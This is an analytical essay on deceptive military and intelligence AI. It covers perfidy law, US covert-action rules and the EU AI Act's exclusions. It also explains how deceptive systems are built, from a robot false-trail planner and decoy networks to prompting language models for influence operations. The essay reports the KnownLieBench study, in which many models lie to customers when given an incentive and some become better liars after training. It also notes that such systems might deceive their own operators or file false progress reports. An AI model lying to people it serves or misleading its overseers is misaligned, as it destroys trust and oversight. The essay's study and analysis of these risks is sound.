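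This forgery, like the one that misdirected the battalion, fakes an enemy officer giving orders. Only the content of the order makes one lawful and the other a potential war crime, so a filter that checks whose voice a model is imitating would miss the distinction. A false surrender used only to gain time might hurt nobody, and Article 37 might not apply. But the US Army manual, as the Federation of American Scientists quotes it, also forbids using a flag of truce merely to gain time for a retreat or for reinforcements.

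### When the victim is a machine

In one part of the toolkit's scenario, hackers discover that an enemy commander is diabetic and send malware to his insulin pump. The malware poses as a legitimate medical provider and makes the pump give him a fatal overdose. The attackers have abused the protected status of medical services to kill an adversary, but no human believed anything false. Some experts think that gaining the confidence of the enemy's computer is enough for perfidy, while others think a human must be deceived.

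In the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei imagine a convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmits the codes of a medical convoy. The enemy's AI classifies it as protected, the weapons system holds fire, and the convoy then releases armed drones that kill the defenders. White, Kwik and Velenczei accept that software does not believe or trust anything, but argue that the law should use a functional test, under which the system relied on the signal if it held fire because the signal indicated protection.

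Their best argument is that building an AI to respect medical signals makes it easier to exploit, so if the law permitted that exploitation, armies would have a reason to make their systems ignore the signals. That would endanger real ambulances. The argument seems persuasive about the rule's purpose, but it requires a strained reading of the words "lead him to believe".

The functional reading also has difficult cases. An attacker might transmit a signal that sounds like random noise but makes the enemy's classifier report a medical convoy. No human would recognise the noise as a claim to protection. White and colleagues would still treat its deliberate use as perfidy, but they acknowledge that perfidy is hard to distinguish from electronic warfare here. Intent is also harder to prove. A state could claim that its system had learned the trick by accident during training, and investigators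 might need access to the system and its design records to show otherwise.

### An AI that learns to abuse protected signs

That excuse could sometimes be true. In the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), Kwik and Adriaan Wiese argue that an AI could start imitating the ICRC without anyone telling it to. (IHL is international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict.) Their example is software that defends a military network, which most people would consider among the less troubling uses of military AI.

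The developer trains the software by reinforcement learning to minimise successful attacks and lets it find the best method. The software may learn from past data that attackers hit ICRC systems less often. It may also have been trained on some of the many web pages about the ICRC's protection. Such software often has camouflage tools, including the ability to set up a decoy that resembles someone else's system. If making the network look like the ICRC's reduces attacks, the training rewards the software for doing so, and the disguise works best against an opponent who obeys the law.

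Kwik and Wiese ran no experiment and report no case in which this has happened. But each step of their reasoning is plausible, and AI systems have already learned unplanned deceptions in games.

The operators could be breaking the law without knowing it. Perfidy requires intent and harm, but Kwik and Wiese read the ban on misusing protective signs as absolute, so misuse would violate it even if nobody planned it and the only victim was another machine. Their reading is strongest for the red cross. Article 38 prohibits only deliberate misuse of the flag of truce and the emblem of cultural property, so operators who did not intend the misuse may have a defence. Kwik and Wiese think that disguising the network as a civilian one for a purely defensive purpose would probably be lawful, since this resembles camouflage. Lawyers disagree about whether a domain name, an internet address or metadata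 counts as a protected sign.

Kwik and Wiese propose two remedies. The first is to add supervised training, in which people teach the software which names, signs and addresses it must never imitate. The software could still invent other defences, but combining this with its other training is technically difficult when it has so many possible actions. The second is the Authenticated Digital Emblem, a digital sign backed by a certificate, which the ICRC is developing and researchers have tested at a NATO cyber centre's exercise. Kwik and Wiese consider it extremely unlikely that an AI could forge one. But the certificate helps only if attackers check for it, and a crude copy of an ICRC website could still fool those who don't.

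### Who must approve deception in the United States

The military approves ordinary battlefield ruses itself. The Army manual requires legal staff to review all deception activities. It prohibits any that explicitly or implicitly target, mislead or try to influence the US government, Congress, public or news media. The lawyers must also look for ways to reduce the chance of doing so by accident. The military can rewrite these rules, but Congress has separately barred the Defense Department from spending money on propaganda inside the United States unless another law specifically authorises it.

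The US government may need the president's approval to secretly influence foreign affairs. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines covert action as government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while keeping the US role hidden. A CIA network of AI-generated dissidents would fit this definition. Before a covert action starts, the president must issue a finding that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the president can approve the action without a written finding, but must produce one within 48 hours.

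The finding must name every agency that will take a significant part in the action. It cannot authorise a violation of the Constitution or a US statute, though the clause that sets this limit does not mention treaties. No agency may spend money on the action until the finding exists.

The president must normally report the finding to the congressional intelligence committees before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances, he can tell only eight congressional leaders, or delay the notice and explain why later. He must also report significant changes to the action. A regulation that the CIA released in 2021 provides for a separate memorandum when the means of carrying out an action change substantially. Replacing human writers with a model that makes up its own lies looks like such a change, but neither the statute nor the regulation mentions AI.

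The statute forbids any covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". Because the rule covers only intended influence, an operation that uses an AI persona meant for foreign readers on a public forum does not clearly break it, even if the persona also misleads Americans.

The legal definition of covert action also has large exceptions. It excludes activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence, and "traditional" military activities. The fake internet users that US special operations forces wanted for gathering information would therefore probably not need a presidential finding. The Pentagon generally informs the armed services committees of secret military operations after they have begun, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*. The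 Philippines vaccine campaign shows how far an influence operation can go under a defence secretary's order. Oversight can thus depend more on who runs an operation and what they call it than on how deceptive it is.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union, unusually, has a statute that directly prohibits some deceptive AI. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans the sale, supply and use of systems that employ subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if they have the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The system must also cause people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm to someone or be reasonably likely to. A chatbot that talks pensioners out of their savings would probably meet these conditions, but one that lies about its name to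 keep a conversation going would not.

The EU AI Act's *Article 2* excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that the exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not on who operates it. A private company that builds fake personas solely for a defence ministry is outside the Act. If the company also offers the product to the police, the product has to comply, although the ministry can still use it for defence. The Act covers police work, as well as Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies.

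The Act has two exclusions for research. One covers systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not tests in real-world conditions. The Commission's examples include studies of how people respond to deceptive stimuli from an AI. A laboratory that trains a deceptive model to test its detectors should therefore be outside the Act. A security firm that sells a phishing chatbot to banks could not rely on either exclusion, but it would probably still avoid the ban, since a supervised test on a bank's staff is unlikely to cause them significant harm.

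The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the ban on deceptive techniques or the exclusions for defence and research. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

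The defence exclusion also applies to the new bans, including the one on intimate images. A European company could not sell a tool for making sexual forgeries on the open market, but the Act would not stop it from making one exclusively for an intelligence service. Such a tool could be used for a tactic that two American law professors, Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, discussed in 2019. The Modern War Institute quotes their suggestion that the US military could use deepfakes to discredit an insurgent leader by showing him behaving immorally.

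Companies that break the Article 5 bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual global turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no regulator had announced any enforcement action in the year after the original bans took effect in February 2025.

### What these laws do not reach

A US intelligence agency could use an AI persona in peacetime to coax secrets out of a foreign official without breaking any of these laws. Article 37 applies only in armed conflict, the covert action statute exempts intelligence gathering, and the AI Act exempts national security. The official's country may treat the operation as espionage but will rarely be able to arrest anyone. In wartime, false orders and decoy signals are lawful ruses. None of these laws treats them differently when a model produces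 them, and none requires a person to approve each lie. The laws also allow a red team to deceive people who have agreed to a test, as long as it does them no serious harm.

Even fewer legal rules cover building such a model. The covert action statute governs operations, and the AI Act excludes military systems and research before release. Article 36 of the Protocol does apply during development, and requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A government might decide that a model for writing false orders is none of these. Even if it carries out the review, Article 36 does not require it to check whether the model will also deceive the government's own side, or whether someone could steal the model.

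## How deceptive systems are being built

Few legal rules cover how deceptive systems are built, so agencies and their contractors can mostly choose their own methods. They can write a program for one kind of deception, such as faking phone signals. They can also tell a general language model to deceive, or train a general model to do so, which changes its weights.

| Route | What the builder supplies | What comes out | Where it tends to fail |
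|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built planner or decoy generator | A model of the target and a list of false signals, or data on what the real thing looks like | False trails, phone signals, fake networks, images | The target never receives the signal, or recognises the fake |
| General model told to deceive | A prompt with a role and a goal | Posts, messages, conversation | The model refuses, or the target checks the claim |
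| General model trained to deceive | Scored examples of deception | Altered weights | Too few good examples, a poor scorer, or side effects that nobody measures |

### A planner that chooses a false trail

Wagner and Arkin's hide-and-seek robots used a deception algorithm simple enough to follow from start to finish. It first decided whether to deceive and, if so, chose a false signal.

The robot begins with a table of payoffs, which lists what it and its opponent would each gain or lose from every combination of their actions. From this it calculates two numbers. Interdependence measures how much each side's result depends on what the other does. Correspondence is 1 when both sides want the same outcome and −1 when one side's gain is the other's loss. With the thresholds that Wagner and Arkin used in their examples, the robot deceives only if

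interdependence > 0.66 and correspondence < −0.33.

The robot would gain nothing by deceiving someone whose actions don't affect it, and if both sides want the same thing, the truth works just as well. The prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by betraying a partner who cooperates, scores 0.8 for interdependence and −0.8 for shared interests, so the robot would deceive. A game in which both players do best by trusting each other scores 1.0 and 0.2, so it would not. The published figures are not entirely consistent. A purely competitive game scores only 0.5 for interdependence and should fail the test, but the paper lists it as a case for deception.

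Wagner and Arkin tried the test on 1,000 random payoff tables, and only 191 warranted deception. But a simulated robot that deceived in those cases still did significantly better overall than one that never deceived, even when a fifth of its deceptions failed.

Suppose the robot decides to deceive and hides in the left of three corridors. The seeker gains 10 points for searching the correct corridor and loses 10 for searching a wrong one. The robot creates a second payoff table to represent the false situation it will try to make the seeker believe. It does this by subtracting 20 from the payoff for searching left and adding 20 to each of the other two.

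| Corridor | Seeker's real payoff | Payoff the robot wants the seeker to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Left, where the robot is | +10 | −10 |
| Centre | −10 | +10 |
| Right | −10 | +10 |

The robot then predicts how the seeker would respond to each false signal on its list, using a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities. In the simulated version, it could place false heat, sounds and tracks in any corridor. In one worked example, putting all three in the right-hand corridor gives a 93% chance that the seeker will search there. The robot sends whichever signal should bring the seeker's expectations closest to the second table. This is much like the Army's "do-think-see" planning, except that the robot calculates probabilities where a staff officer would use judgment.

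The accuracy of the prediction depends on what the hiding robot knows about its target, since a heat source will not fool a seeker that has no infrared sensor. Wagner and Arkin tested this by letting the hider ask up to three yes-or-no questions about the seeker's sensors, which the seeker answered honestly. The deception succeeded in 78% of runs with no questions and 95% with three. The baseline for both figures is high, because a seeker guessing at random among the three corridors would miss the hider two-thirds of the time.

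That baseline also makes the physical robots' 15 successes in 20 trials look less impressive, because a guessing seeker would have produced about 13. The hider had first driven to each hiding place ten times and recorded which coloured markers it knocked over, to learn which trail suggested which place. The 13 trials in which it left the intended trail are more convincing, because the seeker searched the wrong place in all of them. A guessing seeker would be wrong 13 times in a row only about once in 200 attempts. In the other seven trials the hider left the wrong trail, and it succeeded in two of them by luck.

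Wagner and Arkin gave the simulated hider its list of false signals, while the physical robot learned through practice runs which trails to use. They left open the wider question of how a robot might learn to deceive. Each game lasted one round, so the seeker had no chance to become suspicious of fallen markers. They also did not explore what happens when the target builds its own model of the deceiver, as any competent intelligence officer would.

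A short list of signals limits what such a planner can do wrong. But its test for when to deceive doesn't depend on who has authority over the robot, so the robot would deceive its own operator if the payoffs conflicted enough, unless someone added a separate rule about permitted targets. Wagner and Arkin also suggest some uses on people the robot is supposed to help, such as a rescue robot deceiving a panicking victim or a medical robot deceiving a trauma patient to get cooperation.

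### Decoy phones, networks and images

The Pentagon's decoy phones are a much more ambitious system of the same general type. According to Military Times, the Pentagon warns in its solicitation that even periods of inactivity can help an adversary map a sensitive site. A good decoy therefore has to imitate an ordinary day of phone activity believably, and keep doing so after the real people have left.

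The Pentagon aimed the competition at small businesses and scheduled it for 23 September to 21 October 2026. Contractors must first produce a design and algorithms, then a prototype, and finally rugged devices with mission-planning software. The software would presumably need records of how real phones behave in the area.

Fooling advanced AI may be difficult with this hardware. If one soldier carries a puck that imitates four phones, all four will always appear in the same place, and an analyst could look for that pattern. The technology may also spread through ordinary sales. According to the solicitation, it "directly translates" to protecting companies from commercial espionage, so the Pentagon is already thinking of buyers outside the armed forces.

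In May 2025, the US Air Force asked for a different kind of decoy, according to *AI/ML-Generated Decoy Networks* in the contract database HigherGov. It wanted software to build fake computer networks, known as honeypots, that waste hackers' time and let defenders study their methods. The Air Force said earlier honeypots took too much work to create and were largely ineffective against experts, who could easily tell they were fake.

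Its proposed remedy was to train the software on live networks so that it could imitate their users, data and traffic. The decoy would then change over time as a real network does, and adapt to the intruder's actions. Operators could choose whether it responded automatically, partly automatically or only on their command. However, a decoy that copied a live network too faithfully could reveal the real network's layout to the intruder.

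AI-generated images could replace some physical decoys. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (Meier, 2025), a report for the Swiss defence procurement office, discusses fake photographs of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher. Such pictures might mislead an enemy about where the launchers are or how many exist. The usual tool is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in steps. An operator types a description and gets an image within seconds.

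The first image a model generates may well show a launcher with the wrong number of axles, but giving the model an outline to follow makes such mistakes less likely. Meier also describes models that generate satellite images from map data, and Text2Earth, a 2025 model that covers the whole globe and can add infrastructure to an existing image.

When Meier wrote, checking the images took much longer than making them. The model could get geometry, anatomy or lettering wrong, and fixing one flaw often introduced another. There was no reliable automatic test for realism, so a person had to judge each picture. This was the main obstacle to what may be the report's most novel tactic, which is to release so many fakes that enemy analysts cannot keep up, or to use them to bury a genuine photograph that has leaked. Image generators have improved since then, so the obstacle is probably smaller now.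 Even then, the 1,276 participants in one study Meier cites misclassified about half of the synthetic images they saw.

A convincing picture still has to reach the enemy through a source he trusts. Meier imagines hackers slipping fake satellite images into the commercial supply that an enemy buys from, which would be hard to do. Without that access, deceivers have to assume the enemy will check a fake photograph against commercial satellite images, as he would any other false story.

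### Telling a general model to deceive

A decoy generator is useless in conversation. For that, the quickest option is to write a prompt for an existing language model.

US Special Operations Command was already asking industry for deepfakes by early 2023, according to The Intercept's *U.S. SOCOM Procurement Document Announcing Desire to Utilize Deepfakes* (2023). The command's 2025 wish list, which Biddle reviewed for the same outlet, calls for a contractor to supply AI agents, or systems of several language models, with "specialized roles to increase the scale of influence operations". Its aims include suppressing "dissenting arguments" overseas. According to the document, online discussion moves too fast for military personnel to engage with properly, whereas a program could "control narratives and influence audiences in real time". The command hopes to buy the items on the list within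 five to seven years, so the list does not describe a working system.

*Channeling Augustus*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, outlines possible roles for the agents. Some collect material from sources that people have approved, while others verify and sort it, summarise it for commanders, suggest when and where to publish, or write the messages. An operator could assign all these roles with prompts, and none obviously requires a model trained to deceive. The same agents could spread accurate or false information, depending on the operator's instructions.

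The command's spokesman, Dan Lessard, told Biddle that the Pentagon's rules for responsible AI require "human oversight and decision-making". He also said the command's online influence work follows US law and policy and does not target the American public.

Human decision-making is hard to reconcile with real-time influence. If a person approves every post, the system will still have the delay criticized in the document. If people only set the goals and monitor the results, the model will decide what to tell each reader. Lessard's assurance is compatible with either arrangement, but it means much less under the second.

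The command has since pursued agents for other purposes. CDO Magazine (2025) reported that the command had invited developers to demonstrate agents at an air force range in Florida in April 2026. The event concerned agents in general, so it doesn't show that the command has bought a system for influence operations.

Such a system also may not work well. Biddle cites a 2024 OpenAI report on Iranian, Chinese and Russian campaigns that had used its models, none with much success. However, a study published the same year found that model-written text was nearly as persuasive to Americans as real covert foreign propaganda. The two findings are compatible, since a persuasive message achieves little if few people see it, but both are old by the standards of AI.

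### Testing whether a model will lie

An operator who relies on a prompt to make a model deceive needs to know whether the model will obey it, and everyone who uses the model for honest work needs to know whether it will lie without such a prompt. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) measures both, using a benchmark called KnownLieBench. The models play customer-service agents. This is far from military deception, but it makes false statements fairly easy to identify, because a written rule determines what the company owes the customer.

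The benchmark has 112 cases in eight areas: shop refunds, airline refunds, security deposits, subscriptions, billing disputes, health insurance, vehicle recalls and debt collection. In 64 cases the customer has a valid claim. The other 48, where the company is right to refuse, test whether the model and the scorer can recognise an honest refusal.

Before each conversation, the researchers give the model the policy and the customer's record and ask what the customer is entitled to. Nothing is at stake at this point. They score the model for lying only if it answers correctly, so that they do not mistake ignorance for deceit. The model then handles the case under one of three prompts:

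- The honest control tells it to resolve the request accurately and according to policy.
- The incentive prompt says that paying the customer would count against its performance. In the refund cases, it tells the model to avoid a cash refund "by any means available". It never mentions lying.
- The instructed prompt tells it to deny the claim and give a false explanation. It includes sample lies, and tells the model to keep the customer's trust.

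Another language model plays the customer, starting with high, medium or low trust in the agent. The customer can look up the real policy at every trust level, but does so more often when trust is low. The agent has up to ten turns in each conversation, which ends with an action such as issuing the refund or store credit. A third model, GPT-5.1, then looks for false claims by the agent and must quote each one exactly. It agreed with human reviewers about 93% of the time in a check of 60 samples.

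Eighteen models each completed all 112 cases under every combination of prompt and trust level, in 18,144 conversations. The table shows how often some of these models lied to customers who started with low trust.

| Model | Lied with the incentive only | Lied when instructed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 35.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.1% | 82.8% |
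| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.0% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.1% | 85.9% |

On average, the 18 models lied in about 24% of cases with the incentive and 69% with the instruction. In the honest control, no model with a published figure lied in more than 2.1% of cases.

The results separate the capability to lie from the propensity to lie quite well. MiniMax-M2.7 almost never lied when given only an incentive but usually did when told to, which is close to what an agency would want. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half the cases without being told to. However, the incentive prompt is forceful, and some people would read "by any means available" as a hint to lie.

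GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 never lied to this customer under these prompts, but that does not show that they are unable to lie. Either might behave differently if the prompt described a lawful military ruse, which the benchmark did not test. Still, an agency could not assume that a prompt would be enough to make one of these models deceive.

The knowledge check confirms only that the model has the right information about what the company owes, but the judge also counts other false claims, such as an invented deadline, as lies. The researchers therefore recounted the results for the 15 models whose transcripts they still had, leaving out conversations in which the agent told the customer about the correct remedy at some point. The lying rate fell from 21.9% to 14.7% with the incentive and from 63.3% to 52.1% with the instruction, which still left a large gap between the two conditions.

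In a small side experiment, the researchers used a technique that translates a model's internal activity into likely words to measure how strongly that activity favoured "yes" on whether a customer was entitled to a remedy. In the two models tested, the readings were similar under honest and deceptive prompts when the customer asked the question, but the "yes" signal was weaker under the deceptive prompt as the models began to answer. This suggests that information about the correct answer may still be present before the lie begins, but the experiment covered only 16 short scenarios and cannot establish what a model believes.

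### Lying often and lying successfully

In most of the benchmark, a lie counts as successful only if the customer fails to detect it and does not get what the company owes. In debt collection, where the agent demands money the customer does not owe, the lie only has to go undetected. The success rate is the share of lies that succeed, so a model can lie constantly and still have a very low rate.

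The difference can be large, as it was for Gemini-2.5-Flash. With low-trust customers and only the incentive, it lied in six of 64 cases (9.4%), and three of those lies deceived the customer to the company's benefit. When instructed, it told 56 lies, and again three succeeded.

These numbers are small, but instructed lies were also easier to catch in the wider results. Among the 11 models that lied most readily for the incentive, low-trust customers detected 72% of lies told under the incentive and 95% of instructed ones. One likely reason is that the instructed models more often invented a company policy, which a suspicious customer could look up.

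Those 11 models lied about as often to high-trust customers as to low-trust ones, at around 38% with the incentive and 91% with the instruction. But their success rate was much higher with high-trust customers, rising from 18% to 58% with the incentive and from 5% to 43% with the instruction. Garbo and his case officer relied on the same effect in 1942, when they sent the Germans accurate reports to make later false ones more believable.

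The exact rates are probably a poor guide to how often a model would deceive an enemy officer. The simulated customer could always look up the correct answer, while an officer talking to a fake supply clerk may have nothing similar to consult, or may have satellite photographs that are much harder to explain away. The researchers also wrote the rules for how trust affected the customer. But the distinction between lying and being believed should still apply, and it matters when agencies buy these systems, because a contractor who shows that a model lies on command has given very little evidence that anyone will believe it.

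### Training a general model to deceive

If a prompt produces lies that fail, a developer may try training the model. KnownLieBench includes a small test of this. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, work through the cases, then trained it on its scored conversations. They used LoRA, a method that takes little compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

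In one set of experiments, GPT-5.1 scored conversations by judging whether the agent had lied. The researchers rewarded lying in some runs and honesty in others. They also compared training the model to imitate the best-scoring conversations with training it on pairs in which one conversation had scored better than the other. They then tested the trained models on new cases with medium-trust customers.

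| Training | Lied with the incentive | Success of lies told in the honest control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 41% |
| Imitation, lying rewarded | 52% | 77% |
| Imitation, honesty rewarded | 45% | 76% |
| Pairs, lying rewarded | 55% | 59% |
| Pairs, honesty rewarded | 46% | 35% |

None of the changes in the lying rate is clearly distinguishable from chance, so an auditor who only counted lies would have missed the two clear changes in how often lies succeeded. After imitation training, the success rate of lies in the honest control rose from 41% to 77% in one case and 76% in the other.

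Success rose by almost the same amount when the researchers rewarded honesty as when they rewarded lying, so the rise does not show that rewarding lies made the model a better liar. They attribute it to training on these conversations rather than to the direction of the reward. A model trained towards honesty may therefore tell its remaining lies more effectively. But the estimates are very imprecise. With lying rewarded, the real increase could be anywhere between 11 and 63 percentage points. The table's two columns also come from different conditions, so they do not show that lies told under the incentive became more successful.

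In other runs, the researchers based the reward on how the case ended. Rewarding the outcome the company wanted did not clearly increase lying, while imitation training that rewarded the correct outcome reduced it from 51% to 40%. One possible reason for the difference is that the model had far fewer company successes to imitate. Before training, it reached the company's preferred outcome in only 10% of its conversations and the correct one in 49%. A brief, 50-step trial of reinforcement learning changed the lying rate by only two points in either direction. The changes in a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, were in the expected directions but too small to be conclusive.

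These weak effects don't show that training cannot make a model lie more, because a well-funded agency could train for much longer on far more examples. The agency would still need a reliable way to score the results. In the runs that used lie labels, GPT-5.1 scored both the training conversations and the final test, so part of any improvement may reflect systematic errors in its scoring. A military developer would face a similar difficulty because it could train a model against thousands of simulated enemy officers but would have few real ones to test it on.

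### What the choice of route means for containment

Many sanctioned uses of deception do not require training a model to deceive. A decoy phone needs realistic signals, not a language model that lies. For tasks that involve conversation, many existing models already lie when told to. In KnownLieBench, 13 of the 18 models did so in more than 80% of low-trust cases, including open-weight models that anyone can download. Training becomes more attractive if the preferred model refuses or if a cover story must hold up under weeks of expert questioning.

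The builder of a purpose-built decoy can list nearly everything the system can do. The main problems are approving its targets and keeping the equipment and software from people who shouldn't have them.

If a deceptive system is a general model working from a prompt, guarding the model may achieve little, because an adversary can download a similar one and write a similar prompt. The agency has more reason to protect its cover stories, its fake accounts and what it knows about the target. Removing the deceptive prompt does not guarantee honesty, though. Suppose a unit uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write its progress reports, with a prompt warning that poor results will count against the model. The benchmark gives the unit good reason to worry about false reports, even though nobody trained the model to deceive or told it to. It would be sensible to keep such incentives out of prompts for honest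 work, but still test how the model behaves when they are present.

If a model has been trained to deceive, its altered weights need guarding, and the agency's own staff may be using the same model for other work. That is more serious if the dishonesty spreads to tasks the developer never trained the model on.

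## The moral and strategic arguments for and against

Even if a developer built a model that deceived only its authorised target and that no thief could copy, people would still disagree about whether to use it. The moral disagreement is about whom it is acceptable to deceive, if anyone. The strategic one is about whether using AI to deceive leaves a state better off.

### Winning with fewer deaths

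An army may use force to reach a lawful objective. If deception would reach the same objective with fewer deaths, the army has good reason to prefer it. And if a machine can carry out the deception more often or more safely than people can, the army has good reason to use the machine.

*Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes the kind of situation that makes the case for permitting deceptive military AI persuasive. On the night of 5 January 2025, Maurin's first task in a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, was to make a fake radio call, because the staff knew that Russian forces were listening. It is hard to see an objection to that call. A language model could make such calls all night in several voices, freeing the officer for other work.

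Deception rarely replaces force. Even with Operation Fortitude, Allied soldiers had to fight their way through Normandy. The lives deception saves are mostly on the deceiver's side.

Even that saving depends on circumstances. In *Robots that Need to Mislead*, Arkin describes a simulation of birds that mob a predator to drive it away, in which weak birds can bluff by joining in. Bluffing worked best when it brought the mob up to the minimum size needed to make the predator flee. In smaller mobs, complete honesty gave the lowest death rate, because the predator punished bluffers heavily. A decoy army too small to deter an attack may likewise lead to more losses than honesty would.

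The argument also needs evidence that AI saves lives that human deceivers would not. Such evidence will be hard to collect, since historians still disagree about how much Operation Fortitude achieved.

### What war already permits

Arkin also quotes Machiavelli's view that deceit is detestable elsewhere but "laudable and honorable" in war, and concludes that deception has a valuable role in robotic warfare. The reasoning is that war permits soldiers to kill enemy soldiers, and misleading them is a lesser harm than killing them, so it must be permissible too. It makes no difference to the deceived soldier whether the false message comes from an officer or a machine.

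The philosopher Michael Walzer supports the first premise in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), arguing that soldiers lose the immunity from attack that civilians keep. Sissela Bok accepts a version of the conclusion, even though her book *Lying* (1978) sets a strong presumption against all lies. She allows guile where it would be right to resist an attack by force.

But permission to do a greater harm does not include permission to do every lesser one. A soldier may shoot an enemy but may not lure him into the open with a false surrender. In the same chapter of the *Discourses*, Machiavelli limited his praise to fraud against an enemy who does not trust you, and excluded fraud that breaks promises and treaties.

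That test is useful for AI, and it gives different results for different requests from armed forces and intelligence agencies. An enemy headquarters treats every radio message as a possible trick, but someone chatting on a public forum has no reason to treat a fellow member as an enemy. The permission to deceive also applies only in war, while intelligence agencies want to use invented personas in peacetime.

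### Keeping up with rivals

The argument that officials seem to find most urgent needs three premises:

1. Rivals already use AI to deceive.
2. Doing so gives them an advantage.
3. A country that abstains cannot offset this advantage in some other way.

In their New America report, Ryan and Singer conclude that authoritarian states' cultural leaning towards deception, combined with new technology, has very likely opened a "deception gap" with democratic armed forces. They expect Russia to share what it learns about deception in Ukraine with Iran, China and North Korea, and warn that democracies that do not improve will become victims.

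US Special Operations Command appears to reason in the same way. According to The Intercept (2025), its wish list describes tools similar to those China reportedly has. The tools would process large volumes of online conversation to help persuade a population or a single person. Brett Benson and Brett Goldstein, two researchers who had warned about the Chinese threat, recommended that the response be defensive, by mapping and countering foreign AI propaganda.

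Ryan and Singer infer the gap from doctrine, culture and the war in Ukraine, without measuring how often each side's deceptions succeed. They mostly recommend better training, planning and equipment for deceiving enemy forces, so their argument gives little support to fake accounts aimed at civilians.

Some of the best public evidence for those accounts comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026 after the company banned Russian and Iranian users of ChatGPT. OpenAI rated the campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and tracks how far material spreads beyond where its operators posted it. The table also includes a Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

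| Campaign | Main use of ChatGPT | Reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian front organisation in Latin America | Reports to superiors, with some forged material | Press coverage, fact-checks and official denials | 5 |
| Iranian fake journalists | Polishing articles and pitching them to editors | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| Social media comments by the same Iranians | Writing the comments | Few likes, views or replies | 2 |
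| Russian fake institute, supposedly in Israel | Posts promoting its website | Few views, though linked Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |

The evidence clearly supports the first premise. The Russians controlled a supposed research centre through an invented woman named Mia Clark, and its Latin American staff apparently did not know who they worked for. By their own account, the operators also posed as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A Polish report then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

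In Bolivia, the operators of one influence campaign released a fake recording of a water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rate above 1 or 2, but it would be wrong to say that such operations never have any effect.

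It is much less clear that AI gave the Russians their advantage. OpenAI saw them create campaign content in only a minority of cases. They used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their bosses, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) adds that the operators took credit for events they had no part in. Nor does AI explain the false letter or the staff who didn't know their employer, since both methods would have been familiar to Garbo's handlers in 1944.

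The Iranians probably gained more. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI gave them language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which they would have struggled to produce a few years earlier. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

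Other campaigns achieved little. The fake institute's posts attracted few readers, even though it claimed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts. Of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled from its site, 34 had come from elsewhere on the internet. In June, OpenAI had reported in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) that content from two sets of accounts probably based in China had achieved no meaningful spread. According to KQED, OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo had identified the main obstacle two years earlier: a model can produce the content, but somebody still has to get it in front of people in a believable way.

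OpenAI can report only the operations it catches on its own systems, so its figures would miss one that succeeded undetected on another model. Breakout ratings also measure reach, which is easier to observe than a change of mind. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can improve the quantity and quality of these campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. The second premise is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is thin.

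The third premise looks weakest. An American network of fake Bolivian personas would not have corrected the story about the water supply, but a prompt, believable denial or an investigation that exposed the forgers could have. Nextgov's *Inside America’s next information war* (2025) reports that the United States has been reducing its capacity for that work, which weakens any claim that offence is its only remaining option.

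The rivalry argument is stronger on the battlefield. If an army never deceives, its enemy can take every signal at face value, and exposing the enemy's tricks does not change that.

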